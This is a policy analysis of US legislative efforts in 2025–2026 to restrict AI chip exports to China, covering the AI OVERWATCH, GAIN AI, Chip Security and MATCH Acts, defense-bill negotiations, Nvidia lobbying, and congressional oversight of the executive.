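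Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations preferred a ban on all AI chip exports to China. He argued that BIS's January rule had shown that no policy could allow the sales, work in practice and also protect American security. *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), an endorsement from FDD Action, the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, cites his estimate that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Three million chips is more than three times what the January rule would have let China buy, by Khawam's calculation, so McGuire's estimate applies to a much looser policy than the one in force.

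Khawam preferred to extend the review to the most powerful chips too, with informal holds and no emergency waiver. A review would work under different presidents and for different chips, while a ban can outlast the reasons for it. A review would also let an administration quietly drop a sale after hearing that Congress objected. A ban whose limits are fixed until a president is about to leave office signals distrust and invites resistance.

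His proposal depends on cooperation that he himself doubted would exist. The review is a poor way to stop sales that a president is determined to make, but it is better at giving Congress information. Meeks and Warren had to invoke a legal power to demand the H200 records. Under the AI OVERWATCH Act, both committees would have known the quantity and the buyer at least 30 days before each approval. The December text sends the file to the committees but does not require anyone to publish it, so the public might still have had to wait.

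The Washington Examiner opinion article *Say no to veto* objected to both parts of the bill. It made the usual argument about lost markets and research money, and added that a "congressional veto" would serve Beijing's aims by helping Chinese chipmakers. But the article also noted that Beijing was already protecting them by discouraging purchases of foreign chips.

The committee version combined the two designs by banning sales of the strongest chips and giving Congress a review of H200 sales. A review was weaker than a ban, and opponents of the H200 sales most needed a ban on that chip because the president had already decided to allow its sale. No company had permission to sell Blackwell chips to China, so banning them would have confirmed existing policy. The cancellation of licenses and the freeze would have done more than the review to stop H200 sales, but only temporarily.

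### The committee vote

Mast's committee approved the bill 42 to 2, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The two opponents, Republicans Andy Barr of Kentucky and Rich McCormick of Georgia, did not explain their votes at the meeting. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, voted present. He said the bill would begin to turn Congress into a regulator, and "Congress is not a good regulator." He wanted lawmakers to review a sale at the start of the application process so they would not delay production.

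The new ban helped win over the Democrats. Meeks would have preferred to prohibit H200 sales directly, but he welcomed a tier that he said would stop Blackwell sales for at least two years. *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, also describes the amendment as a two-year prohibition. But as with the SAFE Chips Act, the two-year period applies to the technical limits, and the ban would continue afterward unless BIS changed those limits.

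Republicans could support the bill without openly opposing Trump. Mast said he based his revisions partly on "technical assistance" from the administration, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) presents the bill as writing important parts of the H200 rule into law. When Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, proposed adding a statement that H200 sales to China endangered national security, the committee rejected it along party lines. Mast argued that the statement would disregard the security conditions the bill placed on sales.

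The second vote is a better indication of how the review would work. A 42–2 majority across the whole House would easily override a veto, but members who voted for a review procedure would not necessarily vote to block a sale. The Republicans on the committee wanted Congress to be able to review H200 sales, but they would not endorse a nonbinding statement that the sales were dangerous. Mast himself had opposed the sales, writing on X that others could advise Trump to sell the H200 to China, but "I advise the opposite."

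### The campaign against the bill

White House adviser David Sacks publicly opposed the bill. The week before the vote, he shared a post on X with the comment "Correct." The post said the bill would handicap Trump's ability to position the country against China. It also claimed that "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff were orchestrating the bill, although Mast had written it and all 15 cosponsors were Republicans.

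The bill would have limited the president's freedom to loosen chip export controls, a freedom Sacks had reason to defend. The post described the bill as limiting the president's power to restrict exports, but BIS could still have refused any license or used its other powers to impose stricter controls.

At about the same time, around a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill within two days, among them Laura Loomer and Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale. Khawam reports that their posts shared phrases and arguments. Two posts had a lowercase L in place of the capital I in "AI", which suggests the writers had copied from the same text. Several influencers claimed that the bill would let Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, "greenlight" chip sales to China, but the bill let Congress block a license that BIS wanted to grant, not approve one.

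The similarities are good evidence that someone coordinated the posts, but there is much weaker evidence about who funded them. Model Republic found that several of the accounts had ties to Influenceable, a public relations firm that had run undisclosed paid political campaigns before, but did not identify who had funded this one. It noted that Jensen Huang opposed the bill and that Nvidia stood to lose billions of dollars, which gives the company a motive but does not show that it paid anyone. Nvidia has not confirmed any connection.

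Mast went beyond the evidence when he accused Huang and his "paid minions" of fighting to sell chips to Chinese military companies. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, told the committee that people were "literally being paid" to hold these opinions. Neither produced proof of payment. The campaign had little visible effect on the committee, where 42 of the 45 members who voted supported the bill.

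### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Neither a ban nor a review of licenses would stop smuggling. The Chip Security Act, which Huizenga introduced in May 2025, aimed to make it easier to detect. A version he offered for that year's defense bill (U.S. Congress, 2025) would have required that, within a year of enactment, exported chips be able to verify their location. One way to do this is to time a chip's replies to a server in a known place. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than about 1,000 kilometers away. The same text called for a study of further methods, including their cost and how easily someone could tamper with them. House Foreign Affairs approved the act 42–0 in March 2026, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. By June, Huizenga's text for the next defense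 bill, U.S. Congress' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, began with an assessment of possible methods and a report to Congress.

The Remote Access Security Act, from the New York Republican Mike Lawler, deals with Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries. The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS power over the shipment and transfer of goods, but a company that uses a chip in Malaysia over the internet never receives the chip. The bill would let BIS control remote access and require licenses for it, but would not order BIS to use that power. The House passed the bill by a large margin in January 2026.

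## Chip provisions in the defense bills for 2026 and 2027

A standalone bill that limits the president's export policy has little chance of becoming law, since he can veto it without losing anything he wants. The NDAA is much harder to veto because it authorizes military pay and weapons programs, and Congress has passed it every year for more than six decades. Supporters of chip limits therefore tried to attach them to the NDAA, first with the GAIN AI Act in 2025 and then with three other bills in 2026.

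### How a measure gets into the defense bill

The House and Senate armed services committees each write a version of the bill. They can include a measure from the start, but other committees have jurisdiction over chip exports, so chip limits are usually added later as floor amendments. In the House, the Rules Committee chooses which amendments get a vote. No committee does this in the Senate, where one determined senator can slow the process. The senators managing the bill therefore gather the amendments that nobody is prepared to block and offer them together as a manager's amendment, or manager's package. In September 2024 the package contained 93 amendments, according to Axios' *The tech provisions in the Senate NDAA amendment package* (2024).

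The leaders of the two chambers then negotiate a final text, in recent years mostly in private and without a formal conference committee. The armed services leaders run the talks, but by custom they ask the committees with jurisdiction over a provision to approve it. For chip exports, those are Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs. The leaders of either committee, or the party leaders in either chamber, can usually keep a measure out without voting in public or giving a reason.

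Both chambers vote on the finished text, normally with no chance to amend it. A member who wants a dropped provision back can only vote against the entire defense bill. The negotiators can also add measures that neither chamber has passed. A Senate vote for a chip limit is therefore neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for it to become law.

### The GAIN AI Act's passage and removal

On September 2, 2025, Banks and Warren filed the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to the Senate bill. It would have required companies to offer AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The bill's managers included it in a package of amendments that Washington Technology described as noncontroversial, which here meant little more than that no senator with the power to block an amendment had done so. Nvidia publicly attacked the GAIN AI Act, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, opposed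 it.

The Senate passed its version of the defense bill, which included the GAIN AI Act, on October 9 by 77 votes to 20. The vote covered the whole bill, so it does not show how many senators supported the act. In December the Senate passed the final bill, without the act, again by 77 to 20.

Tim Scott, the chairman of Senate Banking, celebrated the October vote without mentioning the GAIN AI Act. The Senate Banking Committee's *ICYMI* lists three of his priorities in the bill: a housing act, protection for military bases, and an extension of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defense. The GAIN AI Act was within his committee's jurisdiction, but he had not championed it.

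Moolenaar offered a version of the act as an amendment to the House defense bill. The House passed its bill in September without the amendment, and on October 31 he and Krishnamoorthi introduced the measure as a separate bill. Only the Senate text therefore included the act going into the final negotiations, so its opponents could insist on the House text.

In November the White House asked lawmakers to drop the measure. They had done so by December 3, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025), which called the omission a "massive lobbying win" for Nvidia.

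Huang was in Washington that day to see Trump and the Republicans on Scott's committee. Those meetings probably did not cause the result, given the timing. Bloomberg Law published its report shortly before 1 p.m. Eastern, and Huang called it "wise" that lawmakers were leaving the act out. If he influenced the decision, he probably did so earlier.

The final text of the defense bill was public by December 7. Trump announced the H200 sales on December 8, and the House voted on the bill on December 10. Members who objected to the sales could no longer add anything to the bill. No evidence has emerged that the administration waited until the text was final, but the timing was convenient for the administration. If the GAIN AI Act had become law, Nvidia would have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders before it could get an H200 license.

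### The China measures that became law

The House passed the final bill 312–112, and Trump signed it on December 18. Of its measures aimed at China, the most important for AI limits American investment. PLANADVISER's *Trump Signs $900B Defense Bill Limiting Investments in Chinese Tech* identifies this measure as the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act. The act bans some American investments in certain technologies in countries such as China, Russia and Iran, and requires investors to notify the government of others, according to the Office of Senator John Cornyn's *Cornyn, Cortez Masto, Colleagues’ Outbound Investment Measures Signed into Law* (2025).

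The Star's *Trump signs defence bill restricting investment in Chinese tech, military firms* (2025) reported that the law also curbs federal contracts with Chinese biotechnology companies. The Protect Our Bases Act, which Scott sponsored, tightens oversight of foreign purchases of land near sensitive military sites. The Senate Banking Committee's *Chairman Scott Celebrates Key Banking Committee National Security Wins* (2025) describes the investment limits, which it calls Cornyn's FIGHT China Act, as a way to keep American capital from financing the Chinese military.

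These provisions left an odd gap, because the government could bar an American fund from buying shares in a Chinese AI company while licensing Nvidia to sell that company the H200s it needed. For a company short of computing power, the chips are likely to matter more than another investor, though one can defend the difference because an investor may bring expertise and contacts as well as money.

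### Why negotiators dropped the act

The Star reported that Congress finished the bill during an uneasy trade truce with Beijing. Lawmakers were willing to annoy Beijing by passing the investment limits, so the truce alone doesn't explain why they left out a new chip restriction. The reason must be more specific to the GAIN AI Act.

White House pressure is the explanation that best fits the sequence of events. The measure survived the Senate vote in October, when Sacks opposed it but Trump had taken no position. Congress dropped it within weeks of the White House's request. Republicans led both chambers and needed the president's signature, so they had little reason to risk a fight over one provision out of hundreds. Still, a request is weaker than a veto threat, and Republican leaders could have refused if they had cared enough about the measure.

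The evidence about lobbying is harder to interpret. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which is based partly on Bloomberg's reporting, Banks later told Huang at a hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat the bill. Banks was an angry sponsor of the bill, and the quoted remark does not explain how he arrived at the figure. Even if the figure is right, $5 million is about 0.2% of what Nvidia earned from licensed chip sales to China in the quarter to October 2026, so the spending was sensible whether or not it changed anyone's mind.

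Microsoft and Anthropic supported the act publicly and Amazon's cloud unit supported it privately, so Congress heard from well-funded companies on both sides. Nvidia's advantage was that the White House agreed with it. Faisal writes that the company lobbied against the act "with White House backing." If Nvidia helped persuade the White House, its lobbying was part of the reason for the presidential pressure, and the lobbying that mattered happened outside Congress.

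The committees' role deserves more attention. The GAIN AI Act had entered the Senate bill as a floor amendment, without a vote in the Senate Banking or House Foreign Affairs committees. The investment limits had much stronger sponsorship. Ten senators from both parties issued the statement announcing their enactment, including Scott and Warren, the two leaders of Senate Banking. Warren had also helped write the GAIN AI Act, but Scott was silent on it. His silence meant that the chairman most entitled to defend the provision in the negotiations had no stake in doing so, though it does not prove that he blocked it.

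Some people also had honest doubts about the bill. Its backlog test could have stopped a large sale over one small late order, and officials argued that the Commerce Department could give Americans priority without a new law. The sponsors had added to the confusion, since by November there were three different texts. But these doubts would better explain a revision than a removal, since negotiators often rewrite provisions and could have narrowed the backlog test or kept only the right of first refusal.

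More than one of these explanations may be true, since several people had the power to keep the act out and more than one may have used it. Most likely, the White House's request decided the matter, and the lack of a committed committee chair made the request easy to grant. The events of 2026 provide a partial test of this explanation, because Nvidia lobbied again and many of the same objections applied.

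### Three bills in the Senate text

On April 30, 2026, Banks and Warren introduced the Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, Mast's bill to have Congress review chip licenses. Republicans Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts and Democrats Jeanne Shaheen and Catherine Cortez Masto cosponsored it (FDD Action, 2026). In July, the managers of the Senate defense bill included the act in their amendment, along with the Chip Security Act, which targets smuggling, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines.

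A news item that Senator Jim Banks's office republished on July 15 described this as a sign of broad support among senior senators. House Foreign Affairs had already approved versions of all three bills, two of them almost unanimously. Unlike in 2025, Mast had his own bill to protect in the negotiations, and the House negotiators could no longer treat chip limits as something only the Senate wanted.

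According to the same news item, all three bills faced significant opposition in the technology industry, and the administration had not taken a public position on them. Disputes unrelated to chips can also delay a chip measure. The item reported that Democrats had voted against starting debate on the defense bill on July 14 because of the war with Iran and the bill's cost.

Banks's announcement that he had "secured" the inclusion of his act in the defense bill was somewhat premature. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the bill the full House had passed with the one the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed. The full Senate had apparently not yet voted. The GAIN AI Act had passed the Senate before negotiators removed it, while the three bills of 2026 were only in a proposed amendment.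 By December, their fate depended on an agreement among leaders, with or without a Senate vote.

In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing had denounced the proposal as a threat to global supply chains. By late September, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the White House to remove or soften the provisions, according to Mills, and Warren publicly warned against letting corporate profits override security policy. The companies' decision to lobby the White House supports the view that it had been decisive the year before.

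| | Bill for 2026 | Bill for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip measures | GAIN AI Act | AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts |
| Earlier committee approval | None | House Foreign Affairs, for versions of all three |
| Full Senate vote on its own text | October 9, 2025 | Apparently none by mid-October 2026 |
| White House | Asked lawmakers to drop the measure | No public position in July |
| Chairman of Senate Banking | Left it off his list of priorities | Endorsed the bills on December 3 |
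| Status in the first days of December | Out | In, by agreement among leaders |

### The revised AI OVERWATCH Act

The main provision would bar Nvidia and its competitors from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The version that House Foreign Affairs approved in January had a two-year period. The six-month difference matters because Trump's term ends on January 20, 2029. If the period began when the bill became law in late December 2026, two years would last until about a month before he left office. Eighteen months would end in late June 2028, leaving his administration nearly seven months in which it might approve Blackwell sales.

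The starting date could change this calculation. In earlier versions, the period began when the administration gave Congress its strategy for staying ahead of China, which the bill still requires. If that rule remains and the strategy arrives six months after enactment, the period would run until the end of 2028. The earlier versions also continued the ban after the period unless BIS changed the technical limits. Faisal's account, which says "at least", is consistent with this design, in which sales would resume only if an administration wanted them.

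Companies could still sell H200s under license. Before approving a license, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the sale met several conditions, according to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) from the Office of Senator Jim Banks. The sale could not undermine American supply, divert capacity at the world's foundries (factories that make chips for other companies), violate existing limits on buyers and uses, or help unauthorized parties reach the chips remotely. The department would also have to license each export individually.

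The condition on foundries could be the strictest. TSMC makes the H200 and most competing chips in the same factories, so any newly made H200 for China uses capacity that could have served another customer. A strict official could therefore refuse nearly everything except existing stock, while a lenient one could decide that a foundry with room for both orders has not diverted any capacity. As with the GAIN AI Act's backlog test, the department that wants to approve a sale would also decide whether the sale meets the condition.

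Congress would have 30 days to block a license, but its ability to do so depends on the procedure in the final text. Banks and Warren's April bill lacked a fast-track procedure for a resolution of disapproval, without which senators might not get a vote in time.

The revision may also have dropped two of the strongest provisions in the House committee's January version, which would have canceled existing licenses for covered chips and banned many weaker chips designed after the start of 2026. Neither Banks's summary nor Faisal's account mentions them. If the final text omits the cancellation, BIS's approvals for nearly 580,000 H200s would stay in force. The revised AI OVERWATCH Act would forbid sales of only the best chips, although Warren summarized the three bills as "Don't send chips to China".

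The negotiators added a provision against Chinese AI companies' remote use of advanced chips in data centers outside China, which Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, supported. BIS had begun to require licenses for many of these arrangements in November. Writing a similar requirement into law would prevent a later administration from withdrawing it by regulation, but only if the text orders BIS to control remote access rather than merely allowing it to.

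Banks presents the act as writing Trump's own policy into law. That was a fair description in July 2026, because the H200 rule already excluded Blackwell. This made the bill easier for Republicans to support, since it would constrain the president only if he wanted to change that policy.

### Tracking chips and restricting machines

According to Faisal, the Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to make companies either track the location of advanced AI chips abroad or monitor their inventory. For tracking, the chip or its software reports its location, while a company can monitor inventory through records and inspections. Inventory monitoring is easier to introduce for chips already installed, but a dishonest owner can falsify the records. If the department could choose between the two methods, much of the act's effect on smuggling would depend on its choice.

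Nvidia moved first, announcing on November 30 that it would require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. According to Faisal, the software can track processors for U.S. government audits. Nvidia may have been preparing for the law or trying to show that no law was needed. However, Nvidia could relax the requirement, which covered only one kind of customer.

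The MATCH Act deals with China's ability to make its own chips. *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, Rocco's article for Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the act aims to keep China from getting advanced chipmaking equipment through foreign suppliers. The most important of these suppliers are ASML, a Dutch company whose lithography machines print tiny patterns on silicon wafers, and Tokyo Electron of Japan. The United States cannot stop their sales as directly as it can stop Nvidia's. Under the negotiated terms, allied governments would have 150 days to align their controls with American ones.

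Chipmaking machines already in China need spare parts, software updates and skilled engineers to repair them. A ban on new sales limits how fast Chinese factories can expand, while a ban on servicing would gradually reduce what existing factories produce. The original bill would have banned servicing, but in negotiations lawmakers replaced the ban with a requirement that companies such as ASML get American permission to service restricted machines in China. This requirement could be almost as strict as a ban if the Commerce Department refused permission, or have almost no effect if it granted permission routinely. The compromise gave the executive back some of the discretion that the original bill would have taken away.

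The act matters to the chip dispute because the value of an H200 shipment depends on how many chips China makes itself. If equipment limits keep Chinese output near the low estimates, 580,000 H200s would more than double China's supply of new computing power, so Congress would partly offset those limits by allowing the chip sales. Limits on American chips, in turn, give Huawei more customers, and without equipment limits it could eventually expand to serve them.

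The objections resemble those to the chip controls. ASML expected China to account for about 20% of its revenue in 2026, so an American law would be very costly for a Dutch company. Foreign toolmakers would also have a reason to remove American parts from their machines to escape American rules, which Howell called "designing out". Supporters can point to the first Trump administration, which persuaded the Dutch government to keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China. It did so through diplomacy, though, and a deadline set by Congress might make such cooperation harder or might give American diplomats leverage.

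### The controversy over Huang

In November 2026, during the negotiations, press reports described a relationship between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. American officials suspect her of spying for China, Stanciuc reported. Jensen Huang told lawmakers that he did not believe she was a spy, according to Scripps News' *Lawmakers accuse Nvidia CEO of 'willful blindness' to national security risks* (2026). According to The Korea Times' *Trump says Huang statement to Congress sounded 'very truthful'* (2026), he also said that he did not believe he had shared sensitive information with her, and that Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. The article adds that Nvidia reinstated him 11 days after he resigned, following a pressure campaign by Trump.

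Members of two House committees questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in private for more than 11 hours on December 1, and Tim Teter, the company's general counsel, the next day. A committee summary found that the two men appeared to contradict each other on several issues, according to *Highlights From Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before Congress* (Wang, 2026). The committees had not released the transcripts when Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, so outsiders could not judge how serious the apparent contradictions were.

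The affair drew more attention to the chip bills, which had already been in the managers' amendment for four months. PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip* (2026) linked the affair to a wider debate about whether the controls were strong enough. If Megaspeed or a similar company passed chips to China, that would be a reason to track chips and control remote access, but it would have little bearing on whether the government should license Blackwell sales to known Chinese buyers. The controversy still helped the 18-month ban, because all three bills were moving together and opposing any of them had become awkward.

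Nvidia may have lost influence for the same reason. A year earlier, Huang had visited the Capitol as the head of the country's most valuable AI company. Now senators were questioning him under oath about smuggling. Mollman and Feldman reported that Ricketts questioned his credibility and wanted to subpoena Nvidia's directors. Lawmakers who might have listened to the company's objections in private had less to gain from agreeing with it publicly.

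### Scott's endorsement

On December 3, Scott signaled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Politico reporting in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them. Scott gave it shortly before opening the hearing with Huang.

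Scott did not explain in his opening statement why he had decided then, but the statement suggests that the controversy mattered. He spoke of smuggling, middlemen in third countries, and Chinese developers using American chips from Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Hendrix quotes him as saying that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". These concerns support the Chip Security Act and the provision on remote access, but they are not an argument against licensed sales, which Scott's statement did not single out.

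The controversy probably made it harder for him to refuse, but it was not the only difference from 2025, and he may have had other reasons to agree. Negotiators had already shortened the ban and softened the servicing rule, and two of the bills' sponsors, Banks and McCormick, were Republicans on his committee. House Foreign Affairs and the leaders of both chambers were in agreement, so he would have been alone in blocking the bills, on the day he was to question Huang on television.

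His committee also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on December 17. The committee's interest had expanded from Nvidia to the Commerce Department, which approves the licenses and would carry out most of the three bills.

### The president's position

Trump defended Huang throughout the week without taking a clear position on the legislation. On December 1 he called Huang's statement to Congress "very truthful", played down calls for tighter controls on Blackwell, and said that Nvidia's coming products would "make Blackwell obsolete fairly soon." He seemed open to selling Blackwell to China after that. The New Indian Express' *Trump defends Nvidia's Huang after Senate bashing* (2026) reported that on December 4 he said he wanted Congress to finish its hearings. Deccan Chronicle's *Trump Backs Nvidia's Jensen Huang Despite Bipartisan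 Grilling* (2026) reported that he also said he had told Republicans to question Huang as they saw fit.

Trump's remarks about Blackwell conflict with the AI OVERWATCH Act. He judged the chip by how far it trailed Nvidia's newest product, but the bill sets a fixed technical limit, so a new Nvidia generation would not make Blackwell legal to sell. The bill would prevent him from offering Blackwell to Beijing in 2027, though signing it would constrain him very little if he did not expect to make that offer before the middle of 2028.

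Trump had two ways to oppose the provisions. He could ask congressional leaders to remove them before releasing the text, as the White House had done in 2025. No similar request is known for 2026, but the White House made the 2025 request privately, and the press learned of it from others. Once the text was public, he would have to veto the whole defense bill. He did that in December 2020 over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode him. The final votes in December 2025, 312 of 424 representatives (74%) and 77 of 97 senators (79%), also exceeded the two-thirds needed for an override. Some Republicans who vote for a bill would not vote to override their own president, so these percentages are an upper bound on support for an override.

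By December 5, 2026, the three bills were still only part of an agreement. Bloomberg had reported that leaders might release the final text that week. Both chambers would then have to pass it before January 3, 2027, when the new Congress begins and all unfinished bills expire.

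## How far legislators constrained the executive

By December 5, 2026, Congress had not enacted any limit on AI chip sales to China, but legislators can constrain a president without passing a law. The mildest constraint is making officials disclose something they would have kept private, while leaving them free to act as they like. Legislators can also delay a decision or make it politically harder, for example by making an official defend it in public. They can get a sale to go ahead on terms they asked for. Finally, they can forbid it by law.

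Congressional action constrains the executive only if officials would have acted differently without it. This is harder to show than that officials did what a legislator requested, because the president, his advisers and Beijing had their own reasons for what they did.

### The satellite law of 1998

Congress has imposed a binding constraint in a very similar dispute over commercial satellite exports. In March 1996 President Bill Clinton moved control over these exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. His reasons were mainly commercial, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department*, but his administration also used space cooperation as a "carrot" to get China to tighten its controls on missile exports. Trump's chip policy combined the same two motives.

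In the summer of 1998, revelations about Loral Space & Communications and another American space company helped turn Congress against the arrangement. Lawmakers reversed it in the defense act for fiscal year 1999, which Clinton signed on October 17 (Clinton, 1998, *Statement on Signing the Strom Thurmond National Defense Authorization Act*). The act's satellite provisions open with a nonbinding declaration that business interests must not come before national security (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999, Sections 1511-1522*), but the transfer of licenses to the State Department was legally binding. The department took over the licenses in March 1999.

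The law still allowed the State Department to license satellites, but it barred the president from using the more lenient licensing system, and Congress kept that restriction for about 14 years. None of the tools legislators used in 2025 had a comparable effect.

Congress had two advantages in 1998 that it lacked in 2025. Republicans controlled both chambers and had little reason to protect a Democratic president's policy, whereas in 2025 Trump's party led Congress. The revelations about the space companies also gave lawmakers a scandal to respond to. The chip dispute had no scandal of that size until press reports about Jensen Huang and Megaspeed appeared in November 2026.

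### The letters

Letters were the instrument legislators used most. The table shows the main requests and what the executive did next.

| Date | Senders | Request | Next step by the executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 29, 2025 | Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi | Consider controls on the H20 | Required a license for it from April 9 |
| July 18, 2025 | Moolenaar | Briefing by August 8 | Approved H20 sales in August |
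| August 15, 2025 | Six Democratic senators | Answers about the 15% payment by August 22 | Raised the share to 25% for the H200 |
| August 25, 2025 | Moolenaar | A limit tied to China's best chips | Set a fixed limit in January that the H200 meets |
| December 12, 2025 | Moolenaar | Briefing on the H200 by January 15 | Opened case-by-case review on January 15 |
| December 22, 2025 | Meeks and Warren | Licensing records by January 12, and a briefing before any license | Granted the first H200 licenses in February |

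The January 2025 letter is the only one whose main request the executive granted. Officials restricted the H20 ten weeks later, but no public evidence shows that the letter prompted them, and cabinet members later described the restriction as leverage in trade talks. The administration reversed the restriction in July. The main difference between a successful letter and a law is that officials can freely reverse what they granted in response to a letter.

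Most of the other letters arrived after the president had announced his decision. The July letters came too late to prevent the H20 announcement, and although BIS could still have withheld the licenses, it issued them.

Neither Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, nor the Commerce Department appears to have said publicly whether any of the briefings took place. *Nvidia H200 Chip Decision Subject of House China Panel Inquiry* (Roy, 2025) reported the December request but not its outcome. On January 14, 2026, a day before the deadline set in that request, Moolenaar asked for another briefing, on memory supplies, without mentioning the earlier one. This suggests that the department had not yet given it, though officials may have briefed him or his staff in private.

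Meeks and Warren had a stronger claim than the other letter writers because the Export Control Reform Act entitled them to licensing records. But the public did not learn how many H200s BIS had approved until November 2026, ten months after the deadline Meeks and Warren had set, when the Republican majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee released its files. BIS had approved nearly 580,000 chips by then, so the disclosure that legislators forced came too late to affect those approvals.

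Legislators got more cooperation from Nvidia than from the department. The company gave Moolenaar's committee internal records about its work with DeepSeek, and its two top witnesses later sat for long private interviews. A company that needs licenses and fears new laws has much more reason to cooperate with Congress than a cabinet secretary who is carrying out the president's policy.

### Hearings and the Lutnick subpoena

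Legislators got some useful statements from officials by questioning them in person. At a hearing in June 2025, Kessler gave the estimate of 200,000 Huawei chips that became Moolenaar's best evidence against the administration a month later. Democrats likewise used Kessler's statement that BIS had not imposed controls to gain trade leverage. The two statements made the H20 decision harder to defend but did not change it.

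In February 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that Nvidia "must live with" detailed licensing terms for the H200, Khawam reported. This public commitment has some value because a secretary who later waives the terms would have to explain why, but Lutnick was defending terms his department had already written.

The Senate Banking Committee went further on December 3, 2026, during its hearing with Huang, when it authorized its chairman, Tim Scott, to subpoena Lutnick if he failed to testify on December 17. *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026) reports that members approved the motion by voice vote with no audible opposition, and that Scott could issue the subpoena without asking them again. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, had pushed for the motion because Lutnick had already rescheduled once. Lutnick had agreed to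 the new date only the day before, after repeated negotiations with Scott, threats of a subpoena and White House involvement.

The next day Trump called the vote "insulting" and said he did not know why the committee had to issue a subpoena when Lutnick had promised to attend, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says It’s ‘Insulting’ Lutnick Was Sent Subpoena* (2026). The headline and Trump's remark are both wrong, because the committee had only authorized a subpoena in case Lutnick did not attend.

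Committee members wanted to ask Lutnick about reports that he had delayed action against Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said on television that his department and others agreed on adding Megaspeed to a list of companies that threaten national security, but that Commerce "has the pen." Lotz and Pantazi also report that Lutnick had received a highly classified memo warning about Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive.

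A subpoena can compel an official to testify, but it doesn't block export licenses. If Lutnick defied one, the Senate could ask a court to enforce it or refer him for prosecution, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, would decide whether to prosecute. The vote did put political pressure on the administration, because a cabinet secretary now had to defend his department in public before a committee led by his own party. No committee had done this in 2025, when Republicans mostly objected by letter.

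### The bills and the defense act of 2025

None of the chip bills introduced in 2025 became law that year, so none of them forbade a sale. The GAIN AI Act had the best chance of delaying sales, since it was in the defense bill that the Senate passed on October 9.

White House officials took the bill curbing Nvidia's exports seriously enough that on November 20 they were urging members of Congress to reject it, according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). A day later, Bloomberg reported that officials were discussing whether to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. On November 24 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Trump was hearing from "lots of different advisers" and would make the final decision himself, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Weighing Advanced Nvidia Chip Sales to China, Lutnick Says* (2025). Negotiators had dropped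 the bill by December 3, and Trump approved H200 sales to China on December 8.

Within three weeks, the White House removed the one pending measure that would have applied to the H200 and then allowed the sale. This is the strongest evidence that legislators did not constrain the decision. Trump may have waited for the removal before announcing his decision, in which case the measure delayed the H200 by two or three weeks at most. But Lutnick said Trump was still consulting advisers, which would also explain the timing.

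The SAFE Chips Act had even less effect, since Trump approved H200 sales to China four days after its sponsors introduced the proposed ban. The final defense act did not change the rules on chip exports.

### The H200 rule beside the GAIN AI Act

The best evidence of indirect influence is the rule BIS wrote for the H200 in January 2026. Jim Banks, the GAIN AI Act's lead Senate sponsor, and Moolenaar both saw parts of the act in it. The table compares the rule with S. 3150, the final Senate version of the act.

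| Subject | GAIN AI Act | H200 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Right of first refusal | 15 business days for Americans to request the chips | None |
| American orders | No late order for the chip or a comparable one | No export that would delay an American order for any of the seller's advanced chips |
| Factory capacity | No foreseeable loss of capacity for Americans within 12 months | No diversion of foundry capacity from American users |
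| Price | No better terms for foreign buyers | No condition |
| Volume | No cap | Half of the chip's US sales |
| End users | No checks | No military users, and screening of remote users |
| Testing | None | A US laboratory tests each shipment |
| Missing certification | BIS must deny the license | Presumption of denial |

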